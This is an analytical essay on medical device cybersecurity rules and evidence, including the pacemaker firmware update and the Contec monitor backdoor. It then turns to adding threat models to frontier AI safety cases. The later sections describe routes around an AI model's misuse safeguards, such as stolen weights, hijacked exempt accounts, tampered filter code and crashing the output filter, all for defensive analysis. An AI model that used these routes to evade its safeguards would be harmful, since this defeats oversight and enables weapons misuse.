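- The update view follows a patch from the manufacturer to the pump, including any equipment along the way that the manufacturer does not control.
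- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, such as changing a dose.

The multi-patient view covers simultaneous failures, which an analysis of random faults can easily miss. Two pumps rarely break in the same minute by chance, but an attacker can make all 300 fail together. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch every patient.

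The FDA wants manufacturers to state the assumptions in their threat model, and recommends assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can "alter, drop, and replay packets". The flaw in the pump is obvious under this assumption, but a manufacturer that trusted the network might never have looked for it. The threat model should also cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal.

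The manufacturer then scores the risk of each threat before and after adding controls. The application should explain the scoring method and state what level of risk the manufacturer will accept.

One control for the pump is to number every command and make the pump reject any number it has already received. The manufacturer might also build in a maximum dose that no network command can override, or require a nurse to press a button on the pump before a large increase. The FDA recommends this kind of physical confirmation where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. It lists eight categories of control, including authentication, encryption, logging and recovery, and asks for evidence that the manufacturer has implemented and tested them.

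Testing has to go beyond checking that the pump works as designed. Testers would replay recorded commands, send malformed ones and try combinations of small flaws. For penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, the FDA asks how independent and expert the testers were, how long they had, what they tested and what they found. If an outside firm ran the tests, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out unwelcome results.

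The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the pump's software components. The FDA also asks for each component's end-of-support date and for all known vulnerabilities in the device and its components. For each vulnerability, the manufacturer should explain how it was found, assess the safety and security risks, and describe the controls. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, and the FDA wants manufacturers to design these out of the device. An SBOM equivalent for an AI model would have to cover more than software.

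The patch plan names the people responsible and explains how they will learn of new flaws, how often they will test the pump, and how quickly they can release and deliver a fix. The FDA recommends tracking three figures:

- the share of identified vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has patched
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it
- the time from the release of a patch to its installation in devices in use.

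The third figure matters because a hospital may have to take pumps out of service to update them. A manufacturer could release patches promptly and still have most of its pumps running old software.

Finally, the labelling gives the hospital the information it needs to run the pump securely, such as the pump's network connections, safe settings, SBOM and end-of-support date. The manufacturer can leave some risks for the hospital to manage, but the FDA says the manufacturer should first assess those risks and explain them to users. The same principle applies when an AI developer expects its customers to restrict what an agent can do.

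The FDA asks for traceability, so that a reviewer can follow a threat to its risk assessment, the relevant components and the tests. These links resemble the tree in a safety case, and they also need an argument that the list of threats is complete and the responses are adequate. The FDA warns against treating its table of recommended documents as a checklist.

### Exploitability in place of accident rates

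The FDA recommends two risk assessments, one for safety and one for security. The safety assessment follows ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, and normally combines the probability of harm with its severity. The security assessment uses exploitability, meaning how easy it is to take advantage of a vulnerability and by what technical means.

The FDA has become more sceptical of attack probabilities. In 2014, it asked manufacturers to assess the likelihood that someone would exploit a vulnerability. In 2016, it said this probability was very difficult to estimate in many cases. In its current guidance, the FDA says manufacturers cannot calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or models.

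The FDA's discussion of ordinary software bugs shows how an attacker can turn a rare fault into a frequent one. Suppose a rare sequence of key presses makes a device freeze. If a nurse might enter it by accident once a year, the manufacturer could reasonably decide not to fix the bug, but an attacker who learns the sequence can trigger the freeze continuously.

The security assessment for the pump would go roughly as follows:

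1. Rate exploitability. The FDA suggests a tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), version 3.0. Relevant factors include whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something first.
2. Rate the severity of harm on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, which means that a patient dies. An overdose of a strong painkiller could kill, so the pump's flaw is catastrophic.
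3. Combine the two ratings and decide whether the risk is controlled, meaning low enough to accept, or uncontrolled. The FDA wants a definite answer even in borderline cases.
4. If the risk is uncontrolled, add controls and repeat the assessment.

CVSS calculates exploitability by multiplying a constant by a weight for each factor. For an attacker who is on the hospital's network, needs no password, faces no special difficulty and needs no help from a nurse, the calculation is:

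8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.8

The maximum is about 3.9, which applies to an equally easy attack that can be launched from anywhere on the internet. If the hospital disconnects the pump from the network, so an attacker has to reach it in person, the first weight falls from 0.62 to 0.20 and the result falls to about 0.9. The severity stays the same because the overdose would be just as deadly.

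The full CVSS score also includes the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the computer system. These effects are a poor measure of harm to a patient, so the manufacturer needs a separate severity rating. The FDA advises manufacturers to be careful about how any such tool weights its factors. It also allows a simpler approach, which is to use a reasonable worst-case estimate of the probability or set it to one.

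The results then go into the safety assessment. For the pump, the security team reports that someone on the network can repeat a dose, and the safety team adds overdose by this route to its list of hazards. The safety team also checks the proposed controls. Requiring a nurse to press a button would make the attack harder, but it could delay an urgent dose change. The FDA wants the two processes to catch controls that reduce one kind of risk while creating another.

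This division of labour also makes sense for a frontier model, with two changes. First, a safety case about model weights has to specify the attackers it covers, whereas for the pump it is cautious to ignore motive. Exploitability measures how easy an attack is, but not who would want to carry it out or how much they would spend.

The second change concerns confidentiality, because the FDA does not count the loss of confidential information as patient harm. In one of its examples, a faulty database setting lets an intruder read patients' records but not alter them, and the manufacturer classes the risk of patient harm as controlled. Theft of model weights is also a loss of confidentiality, so a developer that copied the FDA's exclusion would leave out one of its most serious threats.

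### The 30-day and 60-day targets

The 2016 guidance contains the most specific deadlines in the FDA's advice, although they are not a general legal duty to patch within a fixed time. A manufacturer normally has to report an uncontrolled vulnerability to the agency under its rules on corrections and removals. The FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

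- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan to fix it.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the vulnerability, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- The manufacturer actively participates in an organisation through which companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

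Suppose a researcher reports the repeated-command flaw after the pump has gone on sale. By day 30, the manufacturer should warn hospitals and might tell them to disconnect the pumps and set doses by hand. By day 60, it should distribute software that rejects repeated commands. Hospitals may take longer to install it, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to follow up with them as needed.

A manufacturer that meets the deadlines may still have to report a vulnerability. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer discovers that an unauthorised user could reprogram an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, because of a password written into its software. The manufacturer distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report because it does not belong to an information-sharing organisation. A manufacturer that leaves an uncontrolled risk in place may face enforcement action over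 the device itself.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes information security in its general safety and performance requirements. Manufacturers must consider it when they develop software, and must specify the security measures needed to run the software as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation is less specific than section 524B. It doesn't mention an SBOM or a patch cycle, and EU guidance supplies much of the detail. Independent certification bodies assess most higher-risk devices in the EU, whereas the FDA decides in the United States. The two systems still share much of their engineering practice. The FDA notes that many regulators use ISO 13485, and that its own recommendations generally align with or expand on the premarket advice that an international forum of device regulators published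 in 2020.

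## How well the medical device rules have worked

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the number of flaws, the time taken to fix them, or the harm to patients in similar devices whose manufacturers applied before and after section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023. The available evidence consists of an audit, lists of warnings and a few well-documented cases, most of them about devices that predate the law.

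This evidence bears on whether manufacturers' paperwork improved, whether devices became more secure, and whether patients became safer. These are separate questions because better paperwork may not make a device more secure, and a more secure device protects patients only if an attacker would otherwise have harmed them.

### Paperwork

Security paperwork has almost certainly improved, if only because the FDA now holds up applications that lack it. Before the law, manufacturers told the public very little about security. The review *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* reports that only 2.13% of medical devices came with a description of their cybersecurity features as of 2016. The share was 22.2% for non-specialty devices and zero for orthopaedic, surgical, urological and gastroenterological ones.

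These figures appear to come from a 2019 study in which Stern and colleagues searched the FDA's public summaries of devices that contain software. The summaries are short, and a manufacturer could describe its encryption to the FDA in detail without mentioning it in the summary. The study therefore measures public disclosure and is weak evidence of how secure the devices were. Its data end about six years before section 524B took effect.

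The FDA explains what leads it to hold an application over cybersecurity, but doesn't appear to publish how often it does so. A count of the applications it holds or questions could help track the quality of cybersecurity paperwork since 2023, though a rise could mean either worse applications or stricter reviewers.

Consultants have partly filled the gap. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Deficiencies* (2026) lists 12 common faults, starting with incomplete software bills of materials (SBOMs). Manufacturers leave out the components that their components depend on, give vague version numbers, or send a spreadsheet where the FDA wants a machine-readable file. According to the guide, an FDA request for more cybersecurity information adds 8 to 12 weeks to a clearance.

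The guide ranks these faults by frequency and severity but gives no counts, and it relies on firms that sell help with applications. One of these firms says it has supported more than 250 submissions without a rejection. The firms mainly see their own clients, and they gain business when manufacturers fear rejection. Their lists can help someone check an application but can't establish how common each fault is. No independent study appears to have measured how complete the SBOMs in FDA applications are.

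The guide describes SBOMs with no link to the threat model or risk assessment, and threat models that manufacturers wrote after settling the design. These faults matter however common they are, because an application with them can contain every document on the FDA's list even though none of the documents influenced the device. The Nimrod safety case had the same weakness.

### Devices in use

Even a very effective law would have changed the average hospital only slowly, because hospitals keep equipment for a long time and section 524B mostly doesn't cover old equipment. The Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that an MRI scanner may still work after decades in use, when cybersecurity support for it may no longer be available. If a hospital replaced a tenth of its original devices each year, about 65% of them would still be in use three and a half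 years after the law took effect, and some of the replacements would be models that the FDA had cleared under the old rules.

GAO's auditors reviewed laws and agency documents and interviewed 25 organisations representing manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. Their report can't show whether the law worked, because they tested no devices and finished nine months after it took effect. It does show that hospitals struggle to act on warnings. Of the 19 organisations that did not represent manufacturers, 14 described difficulty getting federal help. Eight said they or their members had trouble understanding the government's alerts, and six said they did not always know whom to contact or what help existed. Some also said vendors may charge extra for protections such as encryption or antivirus software.

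The most widely quoted figure on hospital equipment comes from a 2022 FBI notice, which reported that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities as of January 2022. The figure predates the law and does not separate medical devices from other connected equipment. GAO repeats the figure without explaining how it was measured.

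Surveys by companies that sell device security deserve little weight. The companies tend to sample hospitals that use their products, and they make money when hospitals worry. They may also count a flaw whenever a component's version number matches an entry in a public vulnerability database, even if no attacker could reach that component. Academic papers then repeat figures like these. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, for example, repeats a claim that three in four infusion pumps leak sensitive information or allow unauthorised access. A hospital would need to know how many of those pumps let an intruder change a dose, but it can't work that out from a figure that combines both problems.

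The FDA's own warnings are a better source, though a small one. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, collected all 18 cybersecurity alerts on the agency's website from June 2013 to January 2025 and classed 17 of them as high severity. Despite the paper's title, most of the alerts concern flaws that an attacker could use, not attacks that took place.

Menon reports a notable increase in alerts over time, but the list of alerts doesn't clearly show one. The FDA issued three alerts in each of 2019, 2021 and 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in January 2025. The lull is not good evidence that section 524B reduced alerts, because the law took effect partway through it and applied only to new applications, while the alerts generally concern equipment already in use. The number of alerts also depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws and which flaws the FDA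 considers worth a public warning.

The list offers some support for requiring SBOMs. Five of the 18 alerts concerned a component that many manufacturers had built into their products, such as the Log4j logging library or the Bluetooth software behind the SweynTooth flaws. One of the five involved IPnet, networking software that some devices still used after its original vendor had stopped supporting it. A hospital with a complete SBOM for each device could search for the component on the day of the alert. There seems to be no good data on whether hospitals do this, or whether they then fix anything.

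More recent research still doesn't establish whether the rules have made devices harder to attack. *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US*, a 2025 gap analysis, compares EU and US guidance with a list of security requirements. This comparison can show which topics the regulators left out, but not how secure the devices in either market are.

### Patients

According to Menon, the FDA confirmed no injury or death from the flaws described in its 18 alerts. GAO cites the health department's finding that medical device flaws do not appear to be among the most common ways into hospital systems. However, GAO also mentions an investigation into a 2017 ransomware attack that affected devices from at least two manufacturers.

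If known harm from attacks was close to zero before the law, injury counts can't show that the law reduced it. The counts also miss injuries from attacks that nobody recognised. A nurse who finds that a patient has received an overdose will probably suspect a wrong setting or a faulty pump, and a pump that keeps poor logs may hold no evidence of an intruder.

The FDA's reporting systems, at least in their earlier form, were poor at catching such events. For *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (2012), Kramer, Baker and colleagues searched three of the agency's databases for security and privacy problems. They found 1,845 recalls, 605 of them for devices containing computers, but little information about security. One report of a security problem took nine months to process. The absence of reported injuries is therefore some evidence that attacks on patients are rare, but it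 isn't strong evidence that none have occurred.

### The pacemaker update

The best-documented repair of devices already in patients' bodies began in August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on heart implants made by St. Jude Medical (later bought by Abbott). The report claimed that attackers could reach the implants through a transmitter that patients kept at home. Qian, Channels and colleagues describe what followed in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. In January 2017, the FDA confirmed that someone with an altered transmitter could drain an implant's battery or make it deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. The company sent a patch to the transmitters over the network, and it is thought to have reached nearly all of those in active use.

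The implants themselves needed new firmware (the software built into the device), and patients had to visit a clinic to get it. The pacemaker version came out in August 2017. The American Hospital Association (2017) put the number of affected pacemakers in the United States at 465,000, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* gave a total of three-quarters of a million.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes three flaws, the worst of which let an attacker get past the pacemaker's authentication. An attack would have been difficult because the attacker needed a high level of skill and had to be within radio range of the patient. The CVSS formula applied earlier to the infusion pump gives this flaw an exploitability score of about 1.6, against 2.8 for the pump, because the attack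 is more complex.

The update also carried risks. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduced an FDA notice that gave the expected rates of malfunction. The last column below applies those rates to all the affected US patients.

| Expected malfunction | Rate | Patients, if all 465,000 updated |
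|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the pacemaker reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | about 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The FDA therefore advised doctors to discuss the update's risks and benefits with patients at their next regular visit, rather than telling every patient to get it. For patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, Abbott's medical advisers suggested that doctors consider doing the update at a clinic that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if the update failed.

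Abbott released similar firmware for its implanted defibrillators in April 2018. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that, two years after the first release, doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 implants of both kinds, or roughly 25% of all active devices. Complications followed 0.032% of updates, or about 130, and most of these were discomfort from the backup pacing. About 0.004% of updates led to further surgery. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and patients may not have reported brief symptoms such as dizziness.

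Saxon and Varma (2020) reached similar results in *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates*, as summarised by Qian and colleagues. Only 24% of active devices had the new firmware. Nine of 220,500 pacemakers and eight of 196,800 defibrillators needed replacing because the update left them stuck in backup mode, or about one in 24,500 of each. Patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to receive the update. Saxon and Varma considered deferring the update justifiable because nobody had reported an attack on these devices.

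*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites an early study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. If that study is typical, most patients went to the clinic but didn't get the update, so missed appointments don't seem to explain the low uptake.

Updating the transmitters but not the implants also created a new hazard. Qian and colleagues, one of whom worked for Abbott, describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator still had the old firmware. It connected to and disconnected from her updated transmitter several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched the defibrillator to backup mode, which lowered the heart rate at which it checked for dangerous rhythms from 160 beats per minute to 146. She then received repeated painful shocks while sitting at home,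 most likely because the device mistook a fast but less dangerous rhythm for a lethal one.

Her case was unusual, but the reset occurred in roughly 250 (0.30%) of about 83,000 monitored defibrillators. All of the devices that reset lacked the new firmware, which responds to the same pattern by switching off radio contact and leaving the heart settings unchanged.

All the documented physical harm in this episode came from the security measures rather than from an attacker. Abbott may still have been right to issue the update, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented, and a flaw can become easier to exploit once it is published. But the harm shows why a security fix needs its own safety analysis. The old firmware's engineers sensibly designed it to switch to a simple mode under attack, but that mode was dangerous for this patient.

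### Enforcement

The Chinese manufacturer Contec makes the CMS8000, a bedside monitor that tracks heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. According to Englert, it came on the market around 2005. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and CISA warned hospitals that its software contained a backdoor.

After an outside researcher reported a flaw in Contec's CMS8000 monitor, CISA tested three versions of the firmware to check the company's repairs. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that the testers looked into odd network traffic and found that the monitor tried to contact a fixed internet address belonging to a university. If the monitor found a certain file there, it copied everything in the folder over its own software, without checking where the files came from or recording what it had replaced. When the testers set up a simulated network with an invented patient, the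 monitor also began sending that patient's data to the same address as soon as it started up.

Contec sent CISA two trial patches, in November and December 2024. The second left the monitor's network connection off at startup, but the backdoor code switched it back on, so the backdoor still worked. A reviewer who read only Contec's description of the change might have accepted the patch. CISA found the problem because it had the firmware and examined the code.

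With no working patch, the FDA told hospitals to unplug monitors that relied on remote monitoring and to disconnect the rest from the network. A patch arrived on 2 July 2025, almost eight months after CISA received a first attempted patch. It removes the monitor's networking, so staff have to be in the room to see the readings (FDA, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*, 2025). The FDA knew of no injuries. It found that some of the monitors might have wireless features it had never authorised, and that another company had sold the same monitor under the name Epsimed MN-120.

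The security company Claroty disputes the word "backdoor". Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the monitor most likely has an insecure design and no hidden function. One reason, SecurityWeek reports, is that the product's own documentation mentions the address. The dispute matters for judging Contec's intentions, over which Florida's attorney general has since pursued the company, alleging in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices* (2025) that it concealed serious security problems. The dispute matters much less for patients, because whoever controlled that address could have replaced the monitor's software whether Contec had planned this or been careless.

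An SBOM would probably not have exposed the problem, because the code was in the monitor's main program rather than in a component from another supplier. Testers could have found the problem before the monitor went on sale by watching its network traffic.

Enforcement has also come through the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the Act. In *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Justice Department alleged that between February 2016 and September 2023, Illumina sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software, gave its security staff too little support, and falsely claimed to follow recognised cybersecurity standards. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

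The case began when Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, sued on the government's behalf. She received $1.9 million of the settlement. According to the department, the government's case rested on the flaws and on what Illumina had told its customers, and did not depend on anyone having attacked a machine. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) advises manufacturers to check that their statements about cybersecurity compliance are accurate. But few security problems can be addressed this way, because such cases depend on sales to the government and usually on an insider coming forward.

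Neither case tested section 524B. Contec's monitor was about 18 years old when the law took effect, and most of the sales in the Illumina case also predated it. Both problems came to light outside the FDA's premarket review, one through an independent researcher and the other through an employee.

### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA has also experimented with asking for an explicit argument called an assurance case, which is built like a safety case but can cover properties other than safety. After years of recalls and injuries involving infusion pumps, it issued draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014 that recommended including an assurance case in each application for these pumps.

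This is the closest US precedent for a premarket safety case for an AI model, but little is public about how well it worked. No study seems to compare pumps with and without assurance cases, or to measure whether reviewers caught more problems. Menon's list includes a May 2015 alert about Hospira's hospital infusion systems and a December 2021 alert about 13 vulnerabilities in Fresenius Kabi's. The list doesn't record whether either manufacturer had submitted an assurance case, so the alerts aren't evidence for or against the approach.

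The later cybersecurity guidance calls for many of the same elements, including traceable links from threats to tests, but does not make an assurance case the standard format. A regulator may drop a format because it didn't help, because reviewers lacked the time to read it, or because manufacturers found it expensive, so the change doesn't show whether assurance cases worked. For those proposing safety cases for frontier models, the pump experiment is evidence that a regulator can ask for them, but not that they reduce harm.

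### What carries over to AI models

A regulator that wants to know whether its rules work has to start measuring before they take effect. The patching figures that the FDA asks manufacturers to track could have been used for this, but no public series of them covers the years before and after 2023. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by publishing, from the first year, how many safety cases it received, how many it questioned and why, and how many security incidents later contradicted a claim it had accepted.

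The Contec patches show the risk of relying on evidence that a developer describes but nobody else examines. If an AI developer reports that it has closed a route to its model's weights, a reviewer should ask whether someone independent tried that route again afterwards. The pacemaker case supports also checking whether the fix itself could cause harm. For example, a developer might program an AI agent to stop work whenever it detects planted instructions, which is sensible for an agent that sorts email but could be dangerous for one that is halfway through changing a chemical plant's settings.

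A decade with few known attacks on medical devices gives no reason to expect equally few attacks on AI models. An attacker who wanted to hurt someone through a pacemaker had to stand near the patient, needed unusual skill and would gain little. The weights of a leading AI model are worth a great deal to companies and governments, and a thief needs to succeed only once. Attackers can also try prompt injection from anywhere, at low cost, against every user of the same model.

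Patching differs even more, and the difference depends on who holds the weights.

| | Implanted pacemaker | Model on the developer's servers | Stolen copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A doctor and a patient | The developer | The thief |
| How far a fix spreads | About a quarter of devices in two years | To every user, once the developer withdraws the old version | Nowhere, unless the thief wants it |
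| What happens if no fix exists | Doctors can monitor or replace the device | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps running |

The developer of a hosted model can change a filter or replace the model for all its users at once, which avoids the slowest part of the pacemaker update, booking 465,000 hospital appointments. But a faulty update would also reach every user at once, whereas doctors could stop updating pacemakers after the first few failed. The developer also has to know what to change. Abbott could limit the commands that its pacemakers accepted by radio, but extra training against one form of prompt injection may leave a model open to a reworded version of the same attack.

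Stolen model weights are harder to remedy than the worst case in the medical device record. In June 2019, the FDA warned that no update could fix the security flaws in some of Medtronic's insulin pumps. The company recalled 11 pump models, and the FDA told patients how to protect themselves while they waited for a replacement. A recall like this works because patients want a safer pump and will hand over the old one. Someone who has stolen an AI model wants to keep it, can copy it, and may already have removed its refusals. A device manufacturer can leave part of its security work until after the sale, but a developer whose safety case depends on keeping the weights secret has to show before release that they will not be stolen.

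## Building the threat model into the safety argument

A developer that has to show before release that nobody will steal its weights needs to make that argument in its safety case. Most developers already have a safety case, or a similar document, that covers jailbreaks and accidents, so in practice they have to add a threat model to an argument written without one. This takes six steps: define the scope, list the attackers, look for attacks on each claim, respond to each defeater, look for compromises that defeat several claims at once, and state what would reopen the case.

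Engineers in other industries have worked out most of the method. In 2018 the British Standards Institution published PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. In *1.4 Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher describe the code's seven-step risk assessment and their trial of one step on a research vehicle. In March 2025 the Safety Critical Systems Club, a non-profit group of safety engineers, released *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*. It gives a framework for a joint safety and security argument and builds on Johnson's idea of synchronisation points.

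There is little evidence on how well these methods work. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reviewed 51 studies of security assurance cases, which argue that a product is acceptably secure. In most of the studies, the people who proposed a method also tested it, and few studies looked at how to check a finished case or keep it up to date. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reported that there were still no model tools or practices for combining safety and human-factors work with security by design.

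### The case before the attack

Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and its developer relies mainly on an output filter to prevent this. The existing case might look like this:

- Top claim: the model does not give novices significant help with biological weapons.
  - Claim 1: the filter blocks nearly all harmful answers.
    - Evidence: skilled testers needed weeks to get past it.
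  - Claim 2: every answer passes through the filter, except answers to exempt customers.
    - Evidence: the design of the service.
  - Claim 3: exempt customers are legitimate researchers.
    - Evidence: vetting records.
  - Claim 4: the developer closes any new way around the filter within a month.
    - Evidence: a response plan and the results of drills.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a much fuller case of this kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer also uses refusal training, identity checks and account bans, and pays a red team to measure how long it takes to get past them. Nearly all of the evidence concerns jailbreaks. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own commitments and a one-sentence assertion that no outsider seems "likely to be motivated and capable of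 removing safeguards". Reviewers can't check this assertion because Clymer and colleagues don't specify which outsiders they considered.

### Step 1: Fix the scope

The scope states which model, versions and uses the case covers, and from what date. PAS 11281 warns that security can change the boundary of the system, the list of systems that affect safety, the people involved and the validity of the designers' assumptions. In the filter example, the boundary must expand to include the servers that store the weights, the system that grants exemptions and the tool that installs new filter code, none of which appear in the original tree.

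The safety case should also cover versions of the model that are never released to the public. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps a version trained to answer every request, which it needs for testing. A thief looking for weapons advice would prefer that version to the public one because there would be no refusals to remove.

The safety case should cover theft from the moment a dangerous version of the model might exist, and tampering from the moment the developer starts collecting data. Starting at release would be simplest, because testing is complete and the developer knows roughly what the model can do, but someone could steal the weights weeks earlier or tamper with the training data months earlier. At those earlier stages, the developer won't yet know how capable the model will be, so it has to plan for the most capable model the training run could plausibly produce.

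A developer with several products also has to decide how many safety cases to write. The UK National Protective Security Authority's *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* describes an approach for railways in which a supplier writes one case for a generic product, and each installation has its own case showing that it meets the conditions in the generic one. An AI developer could similarly write one case for the model and its weights, and shorter ones for its chatbot and its coding agent. This avoids repeating the argument about theft, but a condition such as "the agent never reads outside web pages" can be stated in one document and overlooked in another. A single case is easier to check when there is only one product.

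### Step 2: List the attackers and what they want

NPSA uses a seven-level scale of attackers' sophistication. The lowest level describes people who run tools they don't understand, and the highest describes states that can corrupt a product while it is in the supply chain. A developer can use a scale like this to state which attackers a claim covers. The scale does not describe what attackers want, which affects what they will attack and how long they will keep trying.

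Someone can break a safeguard for an unrelated reason and still leave it broken for a novice who wants to cause harm. It's easy to miss such attackers by considering only those who want the final harm. Clymer and colleagues, for example, dismiss data poisoning (planting harmful material in the training data) because nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens.

| Attacker | Aim | How a novice could benefit |
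|---|---|---|
| Novice | Instructions for a weapon | Uses logins, jailbreaks or copies of the model that others have obtained |
| Criminal group | Money | Buys access to a stolen exempt account |
| State or competitor | The model's military or commercial value | Uses a copy that leaks from the thief |
| Employee or contractor | Money, revenge or an easier job | Finds that the filter no longer works |

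The developer then has to decide how capable to assume each attacker is. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed that attackers would be sophisticated and know the research vehicle well, because once a car is on sale anyone can buy one and practise on it. Similarly, anyone with an account can test a public model's filter. Outsiders can't easily practise on the servers that store the weights, but some employees already know how those servers work. The assumed capability can therefore differ between parts of the system, as long as the case gives a reason for each.

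### Step 3: Ask what attack would defeat each claim

A writer can search for defeaters in at least three ways. One is the claim-by-claim review that Bloomfield and colleagues use, in which the writer also checks whether existing security controls could support each claim. This is the quickest way to improve an existing case, but it can miss an attack on something that no claim mentions.

Mohamad's method, CASCADE, starts with assets, the valuable parts of the system. For each asset, the writer decides which of confidentiality, integrity and availability matter, describes scenarios that would compromise them, and traces the paths an attacker could take. In the filter example, the weights need confidentiality and the filter's code needs integrity. CASCADE takes longer, but it could uncover the software installation tool that the original tree left out. Mohamad developed it for cars and evaluated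 it with a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who found that it fitted the company's way of working. This is evidence that engineers can use the method, but not that it finds more attacks.

The third way is a security-informed Hazop, or hazard and operability study. A team of safety and security experts follows the data from one component to the next and asks what would happen if the data were missing, late or wrong, including through tampering. On the research vehicle, this led the team to recommend checks that the camera feed was live and clear. For an output filter, the team might ask what happens if the filter never returns a verdict. If the server sends the model's answer anyway, an attacker can get past the filter by crashing it.

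A developer that already has a safety case should probably start with its claims, then use a list of assets to look for gaps. In the filter example, this produces three defeaters:

- **Theft of the weights** defeats Claim 2, because a stolen copy answers without the filter, and Claim 4, because the developer can't repair the copy.
- **A hijacked exempt account** defeats Claim 3. The vetting records describe the customer, not the person now using the customer's login.
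- **Tampered filter code** defeats Claim 1, because the filter on the servers is no longer the one that withstood weeks of testing.

Clymer and colleagues' model of misuse can show how much the theft matters. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time needed to get around them. The novice has the same chance of success after r requests as before, but reaches it later:

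p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

If the project needs 200 requests and the novice makes 10 a day, it takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 100 days, it takes 120, and many novices would give up. On a stolen copy with no safeguards, E(r) is zero and the project takes 20 days again.

Theft also undermines the argument for a one-month deadline. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that works on every question appears without warning, and the risk takes about three months to cross the acceptable limit. A developer that responds within one month can act before then, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works. It can't restrict access to a stolen copy, so responding within a month wouldn't stop the risk from eventually crossing the limit.

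People who did not write the case should also search it for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers reason towards the conclusion they want, much as a defence lawyer does, and need opponents with the opposite goal. They recommend a search by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally by outsiders. The team can hold a "pre-mortem", in which it imagines that the case has failed and asks what most likely caused the failure. Their evidence for outside review includes a report that external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Although this is a single report, the advice takes little effort to follow.

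### Step 4: Respond to each defeater

Under the rules that Barrett and colleagues apply, a claim is unsupported if investigators confirm a doubt about it or can't settle the doubt either way. Every claim above it, including the top claim, is then unsupported too. Any one of the three defeaters is therefore enough to block the case until the developer responds. The developer can add a claim with evidence, narrow the top claim or record a residual risk.

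Adding a claim is best when there is a testable control. The developer could guard against tampering by requiring two people to approve every change to the filter and configuring the servers to reject any version without a valid digital signature. It could also send the live service a known harmful request every ten minutes and raise an alarm if the model answers. Each new claim needs its own evidence and may have its own defeaters, such as a stolen signing key.

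New controls can also cause harm. NPSA gives the example of a door that stays locked when its access system fails, which keeps intruders out but traps staff in a fire. Returning an error whenever the output filter fails involves a similar trade-off. NPSA tells organisations to record each such conflict, how they resolved it and why.

Narrowing the top claim makes sense when the developer can enforce the limit. For example, the developer could remove exemptions from the public service and write a separate safety case for exempt customers, who would use a different system. The public service would then have no exempt accounts to hijack. Limiting the claim to cases where nobody steals the weights does not qualify, because the developer cannot enforce that limit.

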